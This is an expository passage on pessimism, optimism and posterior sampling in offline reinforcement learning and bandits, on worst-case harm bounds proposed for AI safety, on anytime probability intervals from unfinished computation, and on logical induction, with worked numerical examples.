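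*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that picking the policy that did best in the data can fail badly, using an example like this one. Suppose a dataset has 900 pulls of a good arm that always gives a reward of 0.5, and one pull of each of 100 bad arms that give 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. About 25 of the bad arms gave 1, so the arm with the highest average reward in the data is a bad one, and a learner that picks it gets 0.25 less reward on average on every future pull.

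Their pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each arm's average. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, enlarged so that the bounds hold for all the arms at once. The good arm's lower bound is 0.42 and no bad arm's is above $-1.47$, so the rule picks the good arm.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let $r(a)$ be the true mean of arm $a$, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the data and $b(a)$ its penalty. If $\hat a$ is the pessimist's choice and $a^*$ is the best arm, then

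$$r(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\ \ge\ r(a^*)-2b(a^*).$$

The first and last steps hold whenever all the true means lie inside their intervals, and the middle step holds because the pessimist chose the highest lower bound. The pessimist's loss is therefore at most $2b(a^*)$, however little the data cover the other arms. In the first example, this bound is 0.09 if A is the best arm, but above 1, and so too large to be useful, if B is the best arm.

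Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove the same for MDPs. They separate two sources of loss. The first is that the data may contain little about the best policy, which no method can repair. The second, which they call spurious correlation, arises because the learner uses the same data to estimate policies and to choose among them, so it favours policies whose value it has overestimated by chance. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the total reward from then on for every action in every state, subtracts as a penalty the bonus that optimistic learners add, and chooses the action with the highest result.

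If the penalty $\Gamma_h$ at each step $h$ is at least as large as the estimation error, the loss over an episode of $H$ steps is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken over trajectories of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't matter. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst case, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

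*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes Hoeffding penalties as overly pessimistic, because they are set as if returns varied as much as their range allows. Penalties based on the estimated variance are smaller when outcomes are nearly predictable, as with an arm whose reward is always 0.5.

A pessimistic learner can also ignore useful information about where the data came from. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number $C^*$. With a single state, $1/C^*$ is the fraction of pulls that are of the best arm, so an expert who always pulls the best arm produces data with $C^*=1$. The pessimist's loss on $N$ pulls is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, which is the best possible when $C^*$ is at least 2. But a learner that knows the expert usually pulls the best arm can copy the most common choice. With $C^*=1.5$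 and 500 pulls, its expected loss is below $10^{-12}$. No setting of the pessimistic rule is best both for data like these and for data with $C^*$ of at least 2.

This weakness disappears when the learner sees one of several states before choosing an arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule is then optimal for every $C^*$, up to logarithmic factors. For MDPs, they prove this for most values of $C^*$ and conjecture that it holds for the rest.

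Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply the worst-case rule to whole models instead of subtracting a penalty from each action. Their learner starts with a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models and finds the one that makes the data most probable. It then keeps every model whose predictions are close to that one's on the states and actions in the data. If $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$ is this set and $V_P^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $P$, it chooses

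$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}}V_P^\pi.$$

The formula is the same as maximin over a credal set, except that the set need not be convex, but the justification differs. Infra-Bayesian learners plan for the worst case because nature may choose it. Uehara and Sun's learner assumes that one fixed model is true and plans for the worst case only because it can't determine which one.

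Suppose the true model is in $\mathcal M$ and future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's loss relative to any rival policy is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $C$ measures how well the data cover the rival's path. The rival may be any policy, including one that uses its whole history, and the data need not cover the other policies. With $\gamma=0.99$, a million models and $\delta=0.05$, the bound becomes smaller than the largest possible loss only when $n$ exceeds about $170{,}000\,C$, ignoring constants. Uehara and Sun say that the minimisation over models isn't computationally efficient.

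### Whether pessimism is the best offline rule

These results don't show that pessimism beats every other rule on every dataset. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao et al., 2021) studies rules that add a multiple of each arm's uncertainty to its average and choose the arm with the highest total. A negative multiple gives pessimism, a positive one gives optimism, and zero gives the greedy rule, which picks the best average. When the number of pulls of each arm is fixed, all three kinds of rule can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(kn)}$ of the best possible worst-case performance, where $k$ is the number of arms and $n$ the amount of data. Minimax optimality is therefore too weak a criterion to favour pessimism.

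Suppose arm A has a mean of exactly 0.60 and the learner chooses between A and B after seeing the results of four pulls of B. The greedy rule and the Bayesian with a uniform prior both pick B if at least three of those pulls succeed. Four pulls are too few to raise B's lower bound above 0.60 or bring its upper bound below 0.60, so the pessimist always picks A and the optimist always picks B. The table gives each rule's expected loss on a later pull.

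| True mean of B | Greedy | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.30 | 0 |

The greedy rule loses at most about 0.04 on average, whatever B's mean is, while the pessimistic rule can lose 0.40. With only two arms, four pulls are usually enough to avoid a bad mistake.

The greedy rule did badly in the earlier example because it had 100 chances to be misled. But no rule has a good worst case there, since the best arm might have been one that appears only once in the data. Pessimism does better if the best arm is well covered, or if the goal is only to match the policies that the data cover. Both conditions are plausible when competent people produced the data, but less so when the data come from poor or random policies, because such data may not cover a good policy.

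### Sampling a model instead of choosing an extreme one

Thompson sampling, which made Leike and colleagues' agents explore, avoids both extremes. Theorists also call it posterior sampling, because the learner draws a model at random from its posterior and plans for that model. In the first example, the posterior probability that B is better than A is about 0.66, so the learner would choose B on its next pull with that probability.

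The method dates from 1933, but its theory is much more recent. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, connect it to optimism. Let $f(a)$ be the true mean reward of action $a$, and let $U_t(a)$ be any upper bound on it that someone could calculate from the data before round $t$. Given those data, the learner's sampled action $a_t$ has the same distribution as the truly best action $a^*$, so $U_t$ has the same expected value at both. Therefore

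$$E[f(a^*)-f(a_t)]=E[f(a^*)-U_t(a^*)]+E[U_t(a_t)-f(a_t)].$$

The first term is at most zero when the upper bound holds, and the second is the amount by which the bound overstates the reward of the learner's action. An optimistic algorithm's regret has the same form, so existing proofs for such algorithms carry over to posterior sampling, even though the learner never calculates $U_t$.

Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, apply posterior sampling to MDPs. They point out that a loose confidence bound makes an optimistic algorithm explore too much but doesn't affect how posterior sampling behaves, because the bound appears only in the analysis.

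*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) argues that posterior sampling outperforms optimism. One reason to expect this is that UCRL2 limits the error for each state and action separately, so its optimistic model can push every estimate to its limit at once. Suppose a path has 100 steps, and each step's estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If each limit is two standard deviations above the estimate, the optimistic model can overstate the path's total reward by 10. In a sampled model, the errors mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.5.

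The drawback is a weaker guarantee than UCRL2's, which holds for every MDP with a finite diameter. Russo and Van Roy's equation holds only if the true model is drawn at random from the learner's prior, so the resulting bounds are averages over the prior.

Uehara and Sun make the same exchange offline. At each iteration, their second algorithm draws a new model from the posterior and uses it to improve the policy slightly. The sampled models differ mainly where data are scarce, so an error in one rarely recurs in the next, and the policy can't keep exploiting it. The learner needs no explicit penalty, but the guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

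Recent work drops conservatism altogether. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns an approximate posterior over the environment's dynamics from the data, then looks for the policy with the highest average performance under it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, take a similar approach with an algorithm called NEUBAY. They report that it is competitive with leading conservative algorithms on D4RL and NeoRL, two standard collections of offline datasets, and sets new best scores on 7 of the datasets. In a bandit experiment, their Bayesian learner did well on low-quality data where conservatism failed.

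Conservative methods often train a policy on short simulated runs, because a learned model's errors build up with each step. Ni and colleagues find that a learner without conservatism needs runs of several hundred steps to avoid overestimating values, and much of their design aims to keep the model accurate over that length. These results show that good performance on standard tests doesn't require explicit pessimism, but they don't give the learner a worst-case guarantee.

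Part of the Bayesian advantage comes from assuming that the policy can adapt during deployment. NEUBAY's policy can do this because it depends on its history. In the first example, committing to A earns 0.60 per pull and committing to B earns 0.67 on average under the uniform prior. A learner that can observe its pulls and switch arms could approach 0.71 per pull over a long deployment, which is the better arm's mean averaged over the prior. This learner regains some of the ability to explore that makes optimism reasonable.

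The other difficulty is the prior. Return to the 100 arms with one pull each, and suppose the learner knows that their true means average 0.25 but not how much they vary. A common way to describe the variation is a beta distribution with a strength $s$, where a low $s$ means that the arms differ a lot. After one success, an arm's posterior mean is

$$\frac{0.25s+1}{s+1}.$$

This is 0.63 for $s=1$ and 0.32 for $s=10$, so the learner picks an arm that succeeded over the one that always gives 0.5 if $s=1$, but not if $s=10$. It can't use the data to choose $s$, because single pulls are equally probable under every value of $s$. The pessimist avoids choosing $s$ and always takes the sure 0.5, so it earns 0.13 less per pull on average if the arms differ a lot.

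### When the truth is outside the set

Optimistic and pessimistic guarantees both normally assume that the confidence set contains the true model. Unlucky samples can make the set exclude it, but Jaksch and colleagues show that for UCRL2, the episodes in which this happens add at most $\sqrt T$ to the regret with high probability. Their proof assumes that the environment is an MDP with the states the learner observes. If it isn't, the set can exclude the true model at every step.

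Jin and colleagues let data collectors choose actions in any way, provided that the rewards and next states follow the true MDP given the recorded state and action. This condition can fail when data collectors act on information they don't record. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease, and the doctors give a drug only to these patients but don't record severity. The drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild cases.

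The records show a recovery rate of 0.60 among treated patients and 0.90 among untreated ones. With 10,000 records for each group, the 95% intervals extend 0.014 either way, so a pessimistic learner withholds the drug from everyone and predicts a recovery rate of at least 0.88. Withholding it would actually give a rate of 0.60, compared with 0.775 if everyone received the drug. Even the worst model in the set is false, and more records would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

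Uehara and Sun's theorem likewise requires the true transition probabilities to be in the class. They note that theorists usually consider this stronger than the corresponding requirement for model-free methods, which only need a class that contains the right value function.

A learner that knows its models may be slightly wrong can widen its set to avoid ruling out the truth, but this can make learning very slow. Linear bandits, which model an action's reward as a weighted sum of its features, show why. Suppose there are a million actions, each with 6,000 features that form a vector of length 1. The vectors can be chosen so that the inner product of any two is at most 0.1 in size. One secret action gives a reward of 0.5 and the others give 0, with no noise. A linear rule whose weights are 0.5 times the secret action's vector predicts 0.5 for that action and at most 0.05 in size for the others,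 so it is never wrong by more than 0.05.

A learner that assumes exact linearity can try 6,000 actions with independent vectors and will almost certainly see only zero rewards. The only linear rule that fits has all its weights at zero, so the learner concludes that every action gives zero reward and stops looking. A learner that allows errors of 0.05 can't make this mistake, because any untried action could still be the secret one, but it has to try about half a million actions on average to find it. Until then, a model error of at most 0.05 leads to a loss of 0.5 per round, ten times the error bound.

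Du and colleagues suggested that features which approximate all the values well aren't enough for efficient learning. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz show that efficient learning is possible if the learner accepts a weaker objective. The example with a million actions shows that the learner may have to accept a loss much larger than the error $\varepsilon$ in the features. The long-horizon case is worse, because finding a policy whose loss is of the same order as $\varepsilon$ can take exponentially many episodes, as *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) reports.

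### The worst plausible model as a safety rule

Some AI safety researchers recommend pessimism even for a learner that can keep collecting data, because one exploratory action could cause serious harm. Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), propose an agent that maximises the lowest expected reward over a set of plausible models of the world. This is meant to prevent the agent from causing kinds of bad events that have never happened before, including ones its designers didn't foresee. Data on past actions can't distinguish a model in which an untried action is safe from one in which it is disastrous, so if both models are in the set, the agent plans for the second.

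*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) uses the worst plausible theory to put an upper bound on the probability that an agent's action causes harm. The method relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, if the data come from a theory $i^*$ with prior weight $P(i^*)$, the chance that the posterior weight of $i^*$ ever drops below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$.

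When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's weight never rises, just as a gambler's expected money never rises in a sequential test when the hypothesis being tested is true. So if the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and the allowed error probability $\delta$ is 0.05, its weight stays above one in 20 million with probability at least 95%.

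The bound on harm follows directly. Let $P(i\mid Z)$ be the posterior weight of theory $i$ after data $Z$, and $h_i$ the probability of harm that it predicts for a proposed action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm is always at most

$$\max_i\ \frac{P(i\mid Z)\,h_i}{\delta P(i^*)}.$$

The maximum includes the true theory, whose posterior weight is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, so the expression can't be smaller than the true probability. Bengio and colleagues also keep a set of plausible theories, chosen by a threshold $\alpha$ on the posterior weights. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the highest predicted probability of harm in the set is an upper bound on the true probability.

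The bounds are cautious because nobody knows $P(i^*)$ and a safe guess has to be low. With the numbers above, a theory that predicts certain harm is enough to raise the first bound to 0.2, even if its posterior weight is only one in 100 million. A guard that blocked any action with a bound above 0.1 would then block the action because of a theory that is almost certainly false. More data can remove such a theory only if the theory makes wrong predictions about things the agent can safely observe.

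The bounds also need one of the theories to be true. Suppose tails counts as harm, and the learner that knows only the 0.4 and 0.6 coins is tossing a fair coin. Once heads lead tails by 100, the learner is practically certain of the 0.6 coin, and any reasonable threshold removes the other coin from the set. The upper bound on the probability of harm is then 0.4, but the true probability is 0.5.

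## Probability intervals from unfinished computation

An interval can also come from an unfinished calculation. Some researchers argue that the reasoner should then report the whole range of values that its work so far leaves possible.

### A sum over four cases

Suppose a doctor wants the probability that a patient will need surgery. There are four possible diagnoses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A slow simulation of each one will eventually give the probability of surgery under that diagnosis. The four results will be 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, so the answer is

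$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.6+0.15\times0.9+0.05\times0.5=0.44.$$

The doctor starts with the most probable diagnosis. When that simulation ends, 0.10 of the total is certain. The other three diagnoses have a combined weight of 0.5, and surgery might be certain or impossible under each of them, so they add between 0 and 0.5. In general, if $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$, $p_i$ is its conditional probability, and the reasoner has solved $j$ of the $n$ cases, then

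$$\sum_{i=1}^{j}w_ip_i\ \le\ P\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{j}w_ip_i+\sum_{i=j+1}^{n}w_i.$$

The answer is the solved part plus anything from zero to the unsolved weight.

| Simulations finished | Unsolved weight | Interval | Estimate from the solved cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 to 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.415 to 0.465 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

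The last column gives an estimate, the solved part divided by its weight, which treats the unsolved cases as if they resembled the solved ones on average. Someone who relied on that estimate after one simulation might sell, for 0.30, a ticket that pays 1 if the patient needs surgery, and would lose 0.14 on average. The interval shows that 0.30 is not a safe price, because its upper end is higher than that.

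The interval also helps the doctor decide when to stop simulating. A buyer offered the ticket at 0.55 can decline after two simulations, because the other two cannot raise its value above 0.48. At a price of 0.45, the choice is still open after three simulations. But a buyer who would otherwise decline can gain at most 0.015 from the fourth, so it is worth running only if it costs less than that. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman) defines the expected value of computation for such choices and applies it to medical decisions.

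The intervals have the same form as Huber's contamination neighbourhoods, with the solved cases as the model and the unsolved weight as $\varepsilon$. Huber's statistician has to guess $\varepsilon$, but the doctor knows it and can reduce it by running another simulation.

### Bounded conditioning

*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) applies the doctor's method on a larger scale to belief networks, diagrams in which nodes stand for propositions and arrows show which propositions depend on which. Computing a probability is fast if the network has no loops. If it has loops, a program can fix the values of a few nodes that together break every loop, solve the network for each combination of those values, and take the weighted sum. The number of combinations doubles with each yes/no node fixed. Bounded conditioning solves the combinations from the largest weight to the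 smallest and reports the interval after each one.

Horvitz and his co-authors tested the method on a 37-node network about intensive-care patients. Fixing the values of five nodes broke the loops and gave 108 cases of about five seconds each, so an exact answer took nine minutes. The interval narrowed roughly exponentially, so most of the narrowing came early.

The interval narrows faster when the weights are more unequal. With 15 independent yes/no nodes, there are 32,768 cases. If each node is equally likely to be yes or no, every case has the same weight, and the program must solve about 27,900 of them to narrow the interval to a width of 0.15. If each node is yes with probability 0.75, about 4,900 cases are enough.

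New evidence can widen the interval. An observation multiplies each case's weight by the observation's probability in that case, which the program hasn't computed for unsolved cases. Suppose a test result arrives when the doctor has finished simulating two diagnoses, and the result has a probability of 0.2 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Their weights shrink from 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.10 and 0.03. The unfinished diagnoses had a total weight of 0.20, and they would keep all of it if they made the result certain, so their share of the total could be as high as $0.20/0.33$, or 0.61. Horvitz and colleagues handle this by putting bounds on the weights.

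### Premises that leave a range

In the doctor's problem, the interval shrinks to a point once the work is done. In other problems it never does. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, asks what can be deduced from sentences that are only probably true. Suppose $P(A)=0.8$ and $P(A\text{ implies }B)=0.9$. The implication fails only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false, which therefore has probability 0.1. That leaves 0.7 for $A$ and $B$ both being true. In the remaining 0.2, where $A$ is false, $B$ might always be true, never be true, or anything between. So $P(B)$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and in general

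$$P(A)+P(A\text{ implies }B)-1\ \le\ P(B)\ \le\ P(A\text{ implies }B).$$

Nilsson's general method lists every consistent combination of truth values for the sentences and gives each one an unknown probability. The distributions that match the stated probabilities form a credal set. The smallest and largest probabilities that this set gives the conclusion are the conclusion's bounds.

Nilsson also describes a way to pick a single distribution from the set by maximizing entropy, which adds as little information as possible to the premises. In this example, it makes $B$ true half of the time that $A$ is false, so $P(B)$ is 0.8. But he sees a use for keeping the interval. A doctor with good reason to believe that a treatment works in half of all cases has more information than one who has no idea how well it works, and only the second should use bounds of 0 and 1.

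Thirty sentences may have more than a billion combinations to list. Nilsson called the full method impractical for as few as a dozen sentences and proposed approximations. The full method also gives no answer until the list is complete.

*Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (Frisch and Haddawy, 1992) presents an anytime procedure without this drawback. The procedure starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and searches for proofs, each of which establishes an interval for the probability of the conclusion. Since all the proofs are sound, the true probability lies in every interval, and the procedure keeps only their overlap. A user can stop it at any moment and get a correct interval, which never gets wider with more time.

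Suppose $B$ certainly implies $A$, $A$ certainly implies $C$, $P(B)=0.2$ and $P(C)=0.6$. One short proof shows that $P(A)$ is at least 0.2, and another shows that it is at most 0.6. Finding them in that order narrows the reported interval for $P(A)$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0.2,1]$ and then to $[0.2,0.6]$.

### Missing premises and missing computation

Frisch and Haddawy distinguish the interval that a procedure has derived so far from the tightest interval that the premises entail. In their example, the upper bound was 1 at the middle stage because the computation was unfinished, and a second proof lowered it. The remaining gap between 0.2 and 0.6 comes from the premises, and only more information about $A$, $B$ or $C$ can narrow it. For the doctor, the tightest interval is the single point 0.44, so all the imprecision comes from unfinished computation.

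A reasoner often can't tell whether more computation would narrow its interval. The procedure may reach the tightest interval without recognising it and keep searching for a proof of a narrower one. Frisch and Haddawy prove that their rules always find the tightest interval for a simple class of problems, in which every implication is certain and connects two basic propositions, but they don't claim this for their full language.

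*Correctness of Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (1997) shows that anytime deduction can also give incorrect answers if the premises are inconsistent, and that it has no systematic way to check for this. For example, no probability distribution satisfies all three of the premises "$A$ certainly implies $B$", $P(A)=0.8$ and $P(B)=0.5$, but a procedure that stops before combining them will still report an interval. The paper proposes testing the premises for consistency by linear programming before starting deduction.

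Consistent premises can still be false. If the patient's real disease is missing from the list of four diagnoses, the doctor's completed calculation still gives 0.44, and every interval computed along the way contains 0.44 but may not contain the true probability. Bounds on a computation therefore account for the error from stopping early but not for the error from a misspecified model. A learner can account for both by computing bounds over a credal set, so that part of the width comes from the set and the rest from the unsolved cases.

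Frisch and Haddawy suggest choosing between actions by computing bounds on each plan's expected value and discarding any plan whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. A reasoner who has to act early can then pick from the remaining plans. *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 1994) develops decision methods of this kind for use with Frisch and Haddawy's system. But if several plans remain, the reasoner still needs a rule, such as maximin, to choose among them.

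### Programs that never finish

A Bayesian learner with more hypotheses than it can run can only guarantee that its probabilities lie within an interval. Suppose it has run hypotheses with a total prior weight of 0.99, and these gave each of the last ten coin flips a probability of one half. The hypotheses it hasn't run might have predicted all ten flips with certainty, in which case their share of the posterior is now 0.91. They might also give heads any probability from 0 to 1 on the next flip. So even if all the hypotheses it has run give heads a probability of 0.5, the guaranteed interval is 0.04 to 0.96.

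Solomonoff induction, the idealised mixture over all programs, is harder to bound because some of its programs never finish. A computer can run more and more of them for longer and longer, adding a program's weight whenever its output starts with the observed sequence. This gives a lower bound that rises towards the sequence's true probability, which is therefore called lower semicomputable. No computable upper bound falls to the true value, because no algorithm can decide which of the programs that have stopped producing output will eventually produce more. Some weight therefore stays unresolved however long the computer runs, whereas the doctor's unsolved weight goes to zero.

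Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that a sequence begins with $x$. In Solomonoff induction, the probabilities of the possible continuations of $x$ can add up to less than $\nu(x)$. Such a $\nu$ is a semimeasure, and the missing amount, $\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa)$, is its semimeasure loss. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which $\nu$ gives 0.25 to sequences that start with 0 and 0.25 to those that start with 1, leaving 0.5 unassigned. There are three ways to interpret the loss:

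- The sequence really may end. There is then a 0.5 chance that no first bit ever appears. For an agent, theorists have read this as a chance of death.
- The loss is a defect in the predictor, and the remaining probabilities should be rescaled, as in the normalised version of Solomonoff induction. Each bit then has a probability of 0.5.
- The loss is ignorance. The chance that the first bit is 1 is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

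Wyeth and Hutter explore the last interpretation. They replace $\nu$ with the credal set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability that $\nu$ does. To evaluate a reward $f\ge0$, they use the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that don't add up:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

Suppose $f$ is 3 when the first bit is 0 and 1 when the first bit is 1. The probability that $f$ is at least $b$ is 1 for $b$ up to 1, and 0.25 for $b$ between 1 and 3, so the Choquet integral is $1+0.25\times2=1.5$. The lower expectation over the credal set is also 1.5, because the worst member gives 0 a probability of 0.25, and $0.25\times3+0.75\times1=1.5$. Wyeth and Hutter use a known theorem to show that the Choquet integral and the lower expectation are always equal for semimeasures of this type. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral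 is therefore a maximin agent.

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, plans with a mixture like Solomonoff's, and its usual formula counts only the rewards that arrive before the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this formula equals the Choquet integral if rewards are never negative and can be zero. The two agree because the worst way to fill in the missing future is then zero reward forever, which has the same value as death.

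If every possible reward is above zero, treating the loss as death or as ignorance can lead to different actions. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per round, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in round $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. If the loss means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If the loss means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per round, which adds another 2/3 and raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3. Only the agent that treats the loss as ignorance therefore prefers the risky policy.

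Wyeth and Hutter's best argument for the credal set is about computability. When rewards are non-negative and meet some technical conditions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below, because the worst case depends only on lower bounds for probabilities, and running programs provides these bounds. Under the death interpretation, such an approximation is generally impossible if rewards can be negative. Updating on evidence often removes the advantage, because the probability of the next bit is estimated by the ratio of two rising lower bounds, and that ratio can rise or fall.

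They don't claim to have shown that an agent should be pessimistic. They know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss matches a real chance of death, but they also say that treating the loss as ignorance doesn't by itself justify planning for the worst case. A well-motivated rescaling might do better.

### Learning by thinking

The usual Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so its ideal reasoner knows the answer to every sum before doing it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good dropped it by allowing what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thought alone.

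A reasoner who wants to know whether 1,147 is prime can sensibly start with a probability of 0.14, since about one in seven numbers of that size is prime. The probability rises to about 0.53 once the reasoner notices that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, and above 0.9 after ruling out every prime up to 29. The reasoner then tries 31 and finds that $31\times37=1{,}147$, so the probability drops to 0. Until that last division, proof alone could justify only the interval from 0 to 1.

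Ian Hacking (1967) explained why such a reasoner need not be irrational. The standard Dutch-book argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses in every possible case. By that standard, paying 0.50 for a ticket on "1,147 is prime" is a mistake, because the ticket can't win. But a bookmaker who hasn't found the factors doesn't know this. Hacking observed that a person can know $A$, and know that $A$ implies $B$, without knowing $B$, because they have never put the two together. He proposed counting as possible whatever the person doesn't know to be false. The argument still rules out paying 0.60 for "prime" and 0.60 for "not prime", since the pair costs 1.20 and pays 1. It also requires the person to price "prime" at zero once they have found the factors. Daniel Garber developed the idea in 1983, partly to explain how discovering that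 a theory implies a known fact can support the theory.

A reasoner who gives "prime" a sharp probability of 0.53 meets Hacking's weaker requirement, so that requirement is no reason to prefer intervals. In his 1991 book, Walley goes further and counts limited computing ability among the sources of imprecision. Defenders of sharp beliefs can accept this, so the remaining dispute is whether a limited reasoner should act on the interval or on its best guess inside it.

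### Bounds that are hard to narrow

The interval is useful because it is guaranteed to contain the exact answer, but narrowing it can take as long as computing that answer. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which none are known.

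One of those problems is to find values for $n$ yes/no variables that make a given logical formula true. We can turn it into a question about probability by building a network in which each variable is a fair coin flip and the other nodes work out whether the formula is true. We then ask for the probability that the first variable is "yes", given that the formula is true. Any guaranteed interval narrower than 0 to 1 must exclude 0 or 1. If it excludes 0, some solution has "yes" for the first variable, so we fix it at "yes". If it excludes 1, some solution has "no", so we fix it at "no". Doing the same for each remaining variable finds a solution if there is one. A method that could quickly give a slightly narrower interval, such as 0 to 0.99, for every such question would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

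This result is about the hardest networks, and real ones, such as the intensive-care network, can be much easier. A reasoner can also give up the guarantee and simulate the network. With 10,000 runs, the frequency of an event is within 0.014 of its probability with at least 95% confidence. This interval is a confidence set for a number that the model already fixes. Simple simulation works poorly for conditional probabilities when the evidence is rare, because only the runs that match the evidence count. If one run in a million matches, it takes ten billion runs on average to get 10,000 useful ones.

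### An uncomputed digit of pi

With the four diagnoses, each finished case narrows the interval, but many calculations don't narrow it until they finish. For example, if nobody has computed a particular digit of pi, proof alone leaves the probability that it is 7 anywhere from 0 to 1. A maximin reasoner with this interval won't pay 0.01 for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is 7, or for a ticket on any other digit, although each digit makes up about a tenth of those computed so far. It would buy all ten tickets together for any total price below 1, because one of them must win.

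A defender of intervals can reply that the reasoner should add a premise, such as that between 9% and 11% of the uncomputed digits are 7s. If the reasoner also treats this digit as typical, it will pay up to 0.09 for the ticket. This is reasonable, but the new interval rests on a generalisation from checked digits, so it lacks the guarantee that made bounds attractive. The reasoner also needs a method for deciding which generalisations to trust. Logical induction is one such method, but it gives a single probability near 0.1 that the digit is a 7, instead of an interval.

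## Logical induction

A logical inductor gives every mathematical sentence a single probability and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slower process searches for proofs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true, so a reasoner that gives "this digit of pi is a 7" a probability of 0.1 must buy and sell shares in it at 0.1. The reasoner may lose some money, but to be a logical inductor it must not let any fast program win an unlimited amount from it while risking a limited amount.

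### What a trader does and what it is worth

The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that lists some theorems each day and never removes any. On day $n$, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

A trader is a program that writes one order per day. For each sentence it trades, the order contains a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into a number of shares to buy or sell. The trader must write the order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, and the formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, it buys a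 tenth of a share of one, sells a tenth of a share of the other, and gains 0.01 whether the sentence is true or false.

A trader's worth depends on the truth assignments that are still open, because shares in sentences with neither a proof nor a disproof are never settled. An open assignment is a way of calling each sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. Suppose a trader buys one share of $A$ at 0.20 and one of $B$ at 0.30. The trader is worth $-0.50$ if both sentences are false, 0.50 if one is true and 1.50 if both are. Once the deductive process lists "$A$ or $B$", the trader is worth at least 0.50, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

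Let $T_i$ be the shares and cash that the trader gets from its order on day $i$, and let $W(\cdot)$ be their value under a truth assignment $W$. The trader exploits the market if the numbers

$$W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big),\qquad \text{for all days } n \text{ and all } W \text{ still open on day } n,$$

have a floor but no ceiling. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 and the proof appears on day 10, a trader that buys one share every day never risks more than 5 and gains 0.50 per day from then on.

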